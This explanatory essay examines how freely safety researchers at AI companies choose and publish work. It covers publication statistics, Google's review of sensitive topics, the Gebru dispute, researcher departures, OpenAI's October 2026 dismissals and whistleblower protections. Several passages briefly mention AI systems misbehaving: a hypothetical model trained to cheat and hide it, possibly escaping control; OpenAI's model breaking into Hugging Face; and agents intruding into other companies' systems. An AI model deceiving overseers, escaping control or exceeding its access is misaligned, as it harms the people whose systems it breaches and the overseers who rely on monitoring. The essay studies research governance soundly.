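| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

If Leila trained a model to cheat on purpose, her study would belong in the category with one paper.

Neither zero means nobody was interested. Google DeepMind had a team working on how AI systems interact, but the search missed its papers, some because their titles lacked the search terms and others because the first author worked elsewhere. Control was a new idea in 2024. By 2026, OpenAI had a programme for containing and monitoring its own models, and much of that work would now count as control.

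A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), compared companies with universities. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk" and "bias", then used an OpenAI model to reject papers that weren't about safety or reliability and sort the rest into eight categories. That left 1,178 papers, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

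The companies' safety papers increasingly dealt with alignment and testing models before release, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for joint papers among the authors' employers and found that safety made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog analysis from January 2026, covers a later period with a rougher method. It used a Google model to sort 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title alone. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

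The safety share of a company's publications can fall even when the company publishes more safety research. If a company publishes 20 safety posts and 5 others in one year, and 30 safety posts and 20 others in the next, the safety share drops from 80% to 60% although the number of safety posts has risen by half. The blog's author suspects something like this happened at Anthropic, where the people who build products may have started to write more. The author also warns against comparing the companies directly, because a post on a company's front page isn't equivalent to an entry in an index of papers.

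*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) counted keywords in 180 OpenAI publications and found that "policy" was most prominent between 2017 and 2019, safety and risk by the early 2020s, and "alignment" more recently. Some of this change in vocabulary must reflect new interests, but researchers may also have renamed work they were already doing.

### How well commercial interest explains the pattern

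Delaney and colleagues considered whether research on each subject would help a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation, or make its products more useful. Human feedback, the most common subject, does well on all three because it makes chatbots less offensive and much more helpful. Research on models deliberately made to misbehave does badly, since news of it could alarm the public or encourage regulation, and a company that had demonstrated a flaw in its own technology might find it harder to defend itself in court.

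Other subjects fit less well. Few customers notice interpretability research, and its benefits to products are indirect, yet it was the second most common subject. Anthropic wrote most of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this. Companies have strong reasons to make their models robust but published only ten papers on robustness, perhaps because a paper on resisting attacks can help attackers.

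Strauss and colleagues make the stronger claim that companies severely neglect the risks of AI in use. They blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that gives priority to unlikely catastrophes. Their main figure is that only 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety, cover any of eight high-risk areas. The figure for universities is only 6%. The table converts their counts for each area into papers per 1,000.

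| Area | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Relative to their output, companies publish about as much as universities do on copyright, over which AI developers faced nearly 30 lawsuits, and on products that manipulate their users. If companies were mainly avoiding embarrassment, they should fall furthest behind universities on these two topics. They publish less than universities on medicine, finance and misinformation, where universities have ready access to hospitals and social scientists, and much more on accuracy, which customers will pay for. So commercial interest seems to explain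 what companies publish a lot about better than what they leave out.

This is weak evidence, because most of the company figures rest on fewer than ten papers. Universities are also an imperfect comparison, since they may publish little on persuasion because companies don't share records of how people use their products.

Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to AI or relationships with it from either companies or universities, so company managers can't be the only reason for that gap. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that people overlook AI's potential to cause addiction and loss of skills, counted more than 2,000 safety papers at the main AI venues in 2025, about 12% of all papers there. The largest subjects were dangerous or private information, and discrimination and hate speech. Discrimination is a popular subject in the field as a whole but not among the companies, so that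 gap is more likely to have a cause inside them. Even so, researchers who care about bias may have chosen to work at universities instead.

### Records that would separate the explanations

Suppose a company publishes two papers a year on whether chatbots manipulate people. Its managers may have refused other proposals, its researchers may prefer other subjects, it may be keeping results secret, or everyone may think that outsiders are better placed to do the work. The company's records might look like this:

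| Explanation | Proposed | Approved | Finished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers refuse | 20 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Researchers prefer other subjects | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| The company keeps results secret | 20 | 15 | 12 | 2 |
| Outsiders are better placed | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Outsiders see only the last column. If they could see all four, they could recognise refusal and secrecy, but they would still need to ask researchers why they had proposed so little. If the work was going elsewhere, they should also find ideas, data or money passing to universities.

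In a publication record, a researcher who proposes nothing because they expect a refusal would look like one who prefers other subjects. Comparing what the same people wrote before, during and after their time at the company could help tell the two apart. If twenty people studied manipulation at university, stopped when they joined and resumed when they left, personal taste would be a poor explanation. New review rules allow another test. If they constrain researchers, papers on the subjects they cover should become rarer or milder while papers on other subjects stay the same.

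### Google's review of sensitive topics

In 2020, Google began asking its researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up certain subjects, according to a Reuters investigation in Insurance Journal, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Researchers already needed a check for trade secrets before they could publish. The new rule covered dozens of topics, including China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. For at least three AI papers, reviewers asked the researchers not to show Google's technology in a bad light.

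One of the three papers was about systems that recommend videos and other content. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns that such systems could spread disinformation and increase political polarisation. The published version said that they could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed every reference to Google's products, and the paper didn't credit Google researchers. Someone counting alignment papers by employer would have recognised this one by its title but missed Google's part in it.

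Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Google, co-wrote a paper showing that language models can reproduce personal details and copyrighted text from their training data. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) describes an email he sent to hundreds of colleagues in February 2021. By his account, the company's lawyers changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and made the team delete the finding about copyrighted text. Cuts like that would also make copyright look like a rarer topic in keyword counts of published papers.

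Google denied trying to control the paper's tone. It said it had no problem with the subject, but that the paper used some legal terms inaccurately. That is a fair reason for lawyers to remove the word "breach", but it doesn't explain why they would object to "concerns".

That month, Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, admitted to staff that the review was confusing. The company promised a questionnaire to identify risky projects and said most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean had said earlier that his researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year. Three altered papers is a small number by comparison, but they became known through leaks, and there may have been others.

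### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru, who led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on large language models. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises the draft's argument that these models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from datasets too large for anyone to check, draw effort away from other research, and can fool people with fluent text. Google was already using such a model in its search engine.

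Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published emails from both sides. Dean wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper, but that the authors had shared this one a day before the deadline and submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers then decided that it ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias.

Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Two months later, her manager's manager ordered her to retract it. She was told that her own manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but that she couldn't know who had written them. She asked for the reviewers' names and exact comments, and said she would agree on a date to leave if she didn't get them. Google said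 it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her.

The evidence on the two-week rule favours Gebru. Colleagues who examined internal review records found that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41% came after it, Vice reported. Google had also approved the paper the day after the authors submitted it for internal review.

It is harder to say who was right about the missing research. The draft had 128 references and mentioned some work on smaller models and on measuring bias, though it argued that this work hadn't gone far enough. Dean later said one environmental figure was wrong by a factor of nearly 100, while Gebru defended the citation. Even if Dean was right, the conference's reviewers could have asked for a correction. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of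 the literature review.

Academic reviewers are usually anonymous too, but authors get their comments in writing, can answer them, and can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Gebru's employer controlled both the review of her paper and her job.

Google couldn't stop the paper altogether, because some of its authors worked elsewhere. A version appeared in January 2021 that listed no Google affiliation and named Margaret Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google dismissed Mitchell the following month for moving files outside the company, which she said she had done to raise concerns about discrimination and about Gebru's treatment.

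### Delays and approvals at Google DeepMind

Carlini stayed for another four years. When he left for Anthropic in March 2025, he explained that getting papers approved had become much harder, particularly since Google had merged Brain, the research group where he began, into DeepMind. A publication count would still have made him look like one of the freest researchers in the company. Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, says that people who hadn't worked with him might think he had been "publishing just fine", but that he had managed it only by forcing his way through regardless of the rules.

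He blamed DeepMind's leaders and praised his immediate managers. He thinks research on AI's flaws should be open by default, and that scientists should write it without the caution of a legal document. He gave his colleagues the details of his complaints but didn't publish them, so outsiders can't tell how many papers were affected or why.

A few weeks later, the Financial Times reported similar complaints from seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), they described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's lead. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* adds that "strategic" papers faced a six-month embargo. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports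 that researchers also said the company had held back work showing weaknesses in Google's models and in OpenAI's. If the company also held back bad news about a rival, it can't have been acting only to avoid embarrassment to Google.

An embargo can make a company's research output appear to fall when papers are only being delayed. If a company finishes ten strategic papers a month and begins to hold each for six months, it will publish 60 in the first year instead of 120, then return to 120 a year. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They suggest that competition and the lab's new responsibility for the Gemini product both contributed. If the missing papers are eventually published, then delay also contributed to the fall.

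Even a six-month delay in publishing could mean that Leila was describing a model the company no longer used.

### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left in September. In a farewell message, he said his team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other team member had left. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

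The team's leader, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whose background is in political damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. This gave a manager responsible for the company's political interests authority over research that could damage them, though it doesn't prove that anyone suppressed a result. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, gave publishing limits as one reason for leaving in 2024. He said that the company's prominence, and the many angles from which it reviewed its output, made it hard for him to publish on everything he cared about.

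OpenAI still publishes on jobs. In April 2026 its global affairs department released *Modeling an AI jobs transition*, which covers 921 occupations and identifies some that face a risk of automation. Cunningham's complaint could still be right, though. Suppose a team completes ten sound studies, five with good news about AI and five with bad. If the company releases four of the good-news studies and one of the others, 80% of what the public reads will be good news, and all of it may be true. Readers could detect the selection only if they had a list of every study the team completed.

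### Reasons to review research

Some review is necessary. Leila's paper might explain how to train a model that cheats without anyone noticing, and someone could follow the instructions. She could publish the finding without the training data, or wait until developers had fixed the problem, but she isn't necessarily the best judge of the danger, since she wants the paper to appear. A safety paper can also reveal how a company makes its models more capable, which would help rivals and perhaps foreign governments. Review can also protect customers' privacy, since some research draws on their conversations.

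Carlini accepts much of this. He says that Anthropic doesn't publish how it trains its best models or designs its products, but treats safety research as something everyone should share. That division is sensible unless a project falls on both sides of it. Leila's does, and a reviewer could honestly call her method a trade secret.

A company can also use "security" as an excuse to hide something embarrassing, and the people affected may be unable to contest it because the evidence is confidential. The company could reduce this suspicion by giving authors written reasons, setting a deadline for decisions, and letting someone outside the product and public relations teams hear appeals. The rules can also affect researchers' jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI cited the mishandling of sensitive information when it dismissed three researchers, who said that their work with outside safety groups was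 part of their jobs.

### Freedom to publish and freedom to investigate

Gebru and Carlini were both free to complete their research, and lost control only when they tried to publish it and Google's reviewers objected. For topics on its sensitive list, however, Google asked researchers to consult lawyers and publicists before they started.

Unpublished research can still do good. If Leila finds that the company's training method teaches models to cheat, and the training team changes it, customers are safer whether or not she writes a paper. Carlini chose Anthropic over a university or a new non-profit mainly for the chance to influence large models before their release. At a university he could have published what he liked, but he would have had much less of that influence.

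He also admits he had "some special treatment", and doesn't know whether Anthropic would give anyone else the same assurances. Like Carlsmith, he had a reputation to bargain with. Publication matters to researchers without a reputation partly because papers are how they get one, and the biologists who accepted lower salaries in return for permission to publish may have had this in mind.

Publication rules can affect which studies researchers begin. Suppose a researcher thinks a paper on cheating has a 50% chance of getting through review and a paper on interpretability has a 95% chance. If she cares only about publishing, she would have to value the cheating paper 1.9 times as much to choose it. The odds of publication won't affect her choice if she cares only about getting the training method fixed. Most researchers probably care about both, so a strict review would move some of them to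 subjects more likely to pass, even if reviewers never saw a paper they wanted to stop.

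## Accounts by people who stayed and people who left

Staff and former staff can explain why they chose one project over another, which nobody can work out from logs of chip use or lists of papers. If a researcher abandons a paper because she expects reviewers to block it, the publication record won't show that, but she might tell a friend or write about it after she leaves. However, people choose whether to speak, and many of them have money or friendships at stake.

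### People without a grievance

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who co-founded the software company Segment, left OpenAI in mid-2025 after just over a year and wrote a mostly warm essay about it. He described research there as bottom-up. When he arrived and asked about the next quarter's plan, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though there was one by the time he wrote. Researchers tended to pick a problem and see how it went. Small groups had built several rival prototypes of Codex, the company's coding tool, without asking permission.

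In *Reflections on OpenAI*, Willison (2025) quotes French-Owen as saying that most ideas start as small experiments and the promising ones go into a bigger training run. A researcher could therefore choose the first experiment independently, but whoever was in charge of the bigger run had to accept the idea before it went further. Leila is in much the same position, since she can choose her pilot but needs someone else to accept the full study.

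French-Owen worked on a product, so he saw safety work from a distance. He thought OpenAI did more of it than outsiders assume, mostly on practical dangers such as self-harm and biological weapons, and less on whether AI systems might seek power. Under the same rules, a researcher who liked the practical problems would have felt freer than one who didn't. His account may also have become outdated quickly. OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people while he was there, so when he left, at least two-thirds of the staff had arrived within about a year. Chen's later description of main bets and a research plan sounds much less bottom-up than French-Owen's account.

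Neel Nanda leads a group of safety researchers at Google DeepMind that gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer models, partly because its own results were disappointing. In March 2025 the group reported that sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's internal activity into separate concepts, were worse than a much simpler technique at detecting users' harmful intentions. It then cut back its research on them. These are scientific reasons, so the group itself seems to have made the choice. But anyone in it who still believed in the older goal would have had to persuade Nanda, and a leader's broad freedom to set strategy can leave the researchers below with less.

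Shah's team can decide which safety problems to study, but the people responsible for Gemini have to agree before a fix goes into the model. If Shah's researchers have ten fixes ready and Gemini has room for three, the researchers first compete with each other, and Shah or another lead presumably has to choose among the fixes.

Joe Carlsmith chose to give up an unusual amount of freedom when he joined Anthropic. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy working out what he thought about AI, and he wrote that people in the field often told him they wished for the same chance. At Anthropic, he would work on Claude's character, a problem the company had already set, and his drafts would need other people's approval.

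Carlsmith showed *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* to both employers' communications staff before publishing it, and said he spoke only for himself. In the post, he still gives a double-digit chance that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future. Anthropic's communications staff evidently didn't insist on removing everything alarming, although Carlsmith hadn't started work yet and could easily have backed out of the job.

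Senior Anthropic staff have been just as blunt since then. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said similar things in a personal capacity.

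They were free to say that AI is dangerous, but Anthropic's leaders say so too. Newton (2026) points out in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Hubinger had given such warnings for years. A current employee's post saying that a manager had turned down the most important experiment would be much better evidence of freedom.

Nanda, Shah, Hubinger and Marks all lead teams, and Carlsmith and French-Owen already had reputations when they joined. Someone in the second year of their first research job might describe the same companies very differently.

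### People who explained why they left

The table covers nine people who left OpenAI or Anthropic and publicly gave their reasons. Its last column separates complaints about a person's own research, such as too few chips or too little freedom to publish, from complaints about the company's direction.

| Person and role | Left | Stated reason | Company's reply, if known | Complaint about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
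| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI governance researcher | April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it neared AGI | Did not respond to Fortune | Direction, and also publishing |
| Jan Leike, joint head of OpenAI's Superalignment team | May 2024 | Too little compute, and safety came second to products | Altman and Brockman thanked him and defended their approach | Both |
| John Schulman, head of alignment at OpenAI | August 2024 | Wanted to concentrate on alignment and hands-on research | Altman thanked him | Neither |
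| Miles Brundage, head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | October 2024 | Wanted more time, independence and freedom to publish | Supported his move | Own research |
| Rosie Campbell, OpenAI policy researcher | Late 2024 | Her team had closed, and changes at the company unsettled her | | Both |
| Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic | February 2026 | The world is in peril, and people there face pressure to set aside their values | Thanked him and noted that he wasn't head of safety | Direction |
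| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI researcher | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users | | Direction |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic pre-training researcher | September 2026 | AI companies are racing to build superintelligence | Two team leaders publicly agreed with parts of it | Direction |
| David Robinson, head of transparency in OpenAI's safety systems group | September 2026 | Criticised the company's internal culture | | Direction |

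Brundage's account is the most useful on discretion, because he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable. Even so, he writes in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that "for me the constraints have become too much". He had no time to work on several subjects he considered important. He also left because he thought people were right to discount policy advice from someone on a company's payroll, and because he had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they should do. He couldn't say which reason mattered most. He advised most people to take a job at OpenAI if they could, and thought safety research suffered less from being inside a company than policy research did.

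Kokotajlo mostly objected to OpenAI's direction, but he too described limits on research. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish work on the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. He and Brundage worked on policy and governance, where a paper can embarrass a company without revealing technical secrets. A researcher who wanted to publish a better way of testing a model might have had much less trouble.

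Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists Schulman's move to Anthropic as part of the crumbling of OpenAI's safety leadership. In his own message, however, Schulman denied that OpenAI had failed to support alignment research and said its leaders were very committed to it. Leike had said almost the opposite three months earlier, and Schulman had taken over much of Leike's job. Schulman may have been being polite, or he may have got more of what he asked for because he was a co-founder.

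Coxon's departure is probably the best known in the table, because his resignation post had 159 million views, but it is one of the least relevant to how much discretion safety researchers have. He had spent three years on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where his job was to make models more capable. He said that staff at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic had but felt locked in a race. A safety researcher at either company could agree with both claims even if she were free to choose her own projects.

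Sharma may have been in that position. He wrote in his farewell letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people, himself included, to let their values govern what they did. He also listed work he was proud of, ending with a study of how AI assistants might distort people's humanity. Commercial demand would not have led to that study, so he seems to have had plenty of strategic autonomy when he chose to leave.

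The evidence on the other three is thinner. Campbell regretted "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture", Futurism reported, and thought she could pursue OpenAI's mission better elsewhere now that her team was gone. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* summarises Hitzig's objection to advertising, which was about a product, not her research. Sputnik's *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026) gives Robinson's job title and the date, but Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was relaying other media. Ecorazzi's *OpenAI Faces Internal Pressure as Safety Leader Resigns* (2026) cites the Guardian for the criticism of OpenAI's culture. "Culture" could include how managers treated Robinson's proposals, so the coding in his row is a guess.

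All four people who complained about the conditions for their own research left OpenAI in 2024, and none of the four who left in 2026 made that complaint. Conditions may have improved, but a resignation letter usually gives one main reason, which tends to be the one that strangers care about. By September 2026 AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, so someone resigning that month had something more dramatic to write about than a refused request for chips.

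### Exit and voice

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of what people do when an organisation they belong to disappoints them. They can leave, which he calls exit, or stay and complain, which he calls voice. Loyalty is an attachment that makes them slower to leave, which gives complaints more time to work. Complaints get much of their force from the threat of leaving, but people who leave can no longer complain from inside. Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. If that holds for safety teams, each departure slightly weakens the next complaint from those who remain.

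A simple calculation shows how hard it is to read a resignation. Suppose the pay and colleagues at Leila's company are worth 3 to her, and her study of cheating would be worth another 10 if it went ahead. A job at a non-profit would be worth 6. If p is the chance that the company lets her do the study, she stays as long as

3 + 10p > 6,

which means that p has to be above 0.3. If a reorganisation cuts p from 0.5 to 0.2, she leaves, and her departure is good evidence that she lost discretion. But suppose that p stays at 0.5 and the non-profit improves its offer from 6 to 9. Staying is now worth 8, so she leaves again, and nothing at her company has changed. Brundage's case had something of both, since he found the limits tighter and also expected to do more good outside.

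Staying is even harder to interpret. If pay and shares were worth 7 to her instead of 3, she would turn down the non-profit's original offer even if she had no hope of ever running her study.

Hirschman pointed out that exit doesn't work properly when an organisation still affects people after they leave. A parent who moves a child out of a bad public school still has to live among the people that school educates. A researcher who thinks her company might cause a catastrophe is in a similar position, because resigning won't protect her from it. She has a reason to stay and argue even if she expects to lose most arguments, so people may stay on a safety team even when they have very little discretion.

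Staying has its dangers too. Hirschman described how officials in Lyndon Johnson's White House gave colleagues who doubted the Vietnam War a recognised role as in-house critics. This eased everyone's conscience and made the criticism predictable. In return, the critics gave up the threat to resign in protest. A safety lead who objects before every launch but always continues working there could end up in the same role.

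Speaking up is less risky for employees when many do it together. Almost 400 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition about slowing AI development. They would be about 13% of the 3,000 staff that French-Owen counted, or a smaller share if the company had grown since. By signing, they showed managers that many staff were worried, without anyone having to say that a particular manager had made a bad decision.

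### The dismissals of October 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on October 1. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that the Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The case bears on discretion because it concerns whom a researcher may consult without asking first.

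Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its model broke into Hugging Face. Balesni had worked on the same investigation. He was also trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, so that people could still check what a model is planning by reading its written reasoning. Wang was a programme manager who had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

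On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committees that oversee safety at OpenAI. They say they never dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". They write that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak did his best to follow them as they stood. According to the letter, Balesni checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and understood that senior people supported the effort. The three also deny that any of them leaked The Information's September story about OpenAI's models becoming harder to monitor.

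Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but that the department didn't. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Her case has no obvious connection to outside safety groups, so it would be wrong to say that OpenAI dismissed all three for talking to METR.

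OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also spoke of a pattern of misconduct, which it didn't link to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). But Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR.

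Later in October the Journal reported that security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI regarded Signal as unapproved but said it wasn't the only reason, according to EconoTimes. Because the messages disappear, OpenAI can't check what the researchers sent, and the researchers can't use them to clear themselves. Using disappearing messages doesn't prove that anyone shared a secret.

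The two sides disagree most sharply about whether the rules were clear. Both could be partly right if OpenAI had a clear general rule about confidential information but no settled rule about what an investigator was allowed to see. The written policies from that August would resolve much of the disagreement, but neither side has published them. OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't release without revealing the information it wants to protect.

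OpenAI had dismissed safety staff in disputed circumstances before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that in April 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. KFGO reported that early in 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed erotic content in ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

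Even if OpenAI was right every time, unexplained dismissals can make other people cautious. Suppose that a phone call to an outside expert would save Leila a week's work, and that she thinks there is a 1% chance it would cost her the job. If she values the job at two years' work, or 104 weeks, the expected cost is

0.01 × 104 = 1.04 weeks,

so she doesn't make the call. A written rule that allowed such calls would bring the risk close to zero and give her back that choice. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI for a rule of this kind. They also urge the company to keep Sam Altman's promise, made on September 12, of ongoing access for independent evaluators much like an employee's. By late October OpenAI said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

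### What researchers may say

A confidentiality agreement prohibits an employee from revealing what she learns at work, such as how a company trains an unreleased model. It normally continues after she leaves. A non-disparagement agreement also forbids criticism, even if it is based entirely on public facts.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to sign a non-disparagement agreement with no end date. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares, and those who signed weren't supposed to mention that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists published the terms, OpenAI dropped them, released most former staff from the agreements and promised not to cancel anyone's vested shares. Because of these terms, the silence of people who left before the change is poor evidence that they were content.

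A month later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried the signatories weren't illegal. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts.

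California has since passed a law aimed at this problem. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act itself. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and they can take it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company.

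The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes Leila but might not have included Coxon. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The list of people Leila can tell doesn't include METR or a journalist, so the section on catastrophic risks wouldn't obviously protect a conversation like Korbak's.

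Other laws help in particular cases. A general California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. A federal statute lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer if they do so only to report a suspected violation. Under federal securities rules, companies may not stop staff from going to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which could matter if a company misled investors about its safety work.

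Suppose Leila finds strong evidence that a model has learned to hide its cheating and could escape the company's control with disastrous results. If her managers ignore it, she can probably take it to the attorney general. But if they had refused her the chips she needed to look for that evidence, she would have nothing to report, because a company breaks no law by turning down a research proposal. After leaving, she could say publicly that she thought the refusal was foolish, but she would have to be careful about explaining why, because the details of the study would probably be confidential.

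William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. He said the team's leaders and many of its main researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. This matches what Kahn's anonymous sources said about the team's chips, but Saunders gave his name and faced a legal penalty for lying, so he had a stronger reason to be accurate. His testimony isn't fully independent evidence, because he came from the same small group as many of those sources. The oath also doesn't show that he was right about how much compute the team should have had.

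### Who speaks and who stays quiet

People who write public letters when they leave are a small and unusual group. Some are setting up organisations that benefit from attention, and some have joined a rival, as Leike did. Many others leave quietly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) links the exit of Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, to a wider leadership shake-up, but that link doesn't show whether he was frustrated, tired or ready for something else.

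Suppose 100 people join safety teams in the same year. Three years later, 60 are still there and 40 have left, including 5 who have written public letters. If 4 of the 5 letter writers, 10 of the 35 who left quietly and 12 of the 60 who stayed felt they had too little freedom, the overall share is 26%, but someone who read only the letters would conclude that it was 80%. With different numbers for the quiet leavers and the stayers, the letters could instead understate the problem.

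Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that the number of people working on the long-term safety of AGI at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This probably wasn't ordinary turnover. If each of the 30 had independently had a 20% chance of leaving that year, the probability of losing 14 or more would have been less than one in a thousand. But the departures can't have been independent, because both heads of a team resigned in the same week, and Kokotajlo told Fortune that he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons.

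People who stay may hold back criticism because they often own shares, want to keep their jobs and may need approval before they publish. They also know things that people who left don't, such as whether conditions later improved. All four OpenAI employees who signed *A Right to Warn* while still at the company did so anonymously. Nanda, who was at Google DeepMind, signed under his own name and said he had nothing in particular to warn about at his current or former employer.
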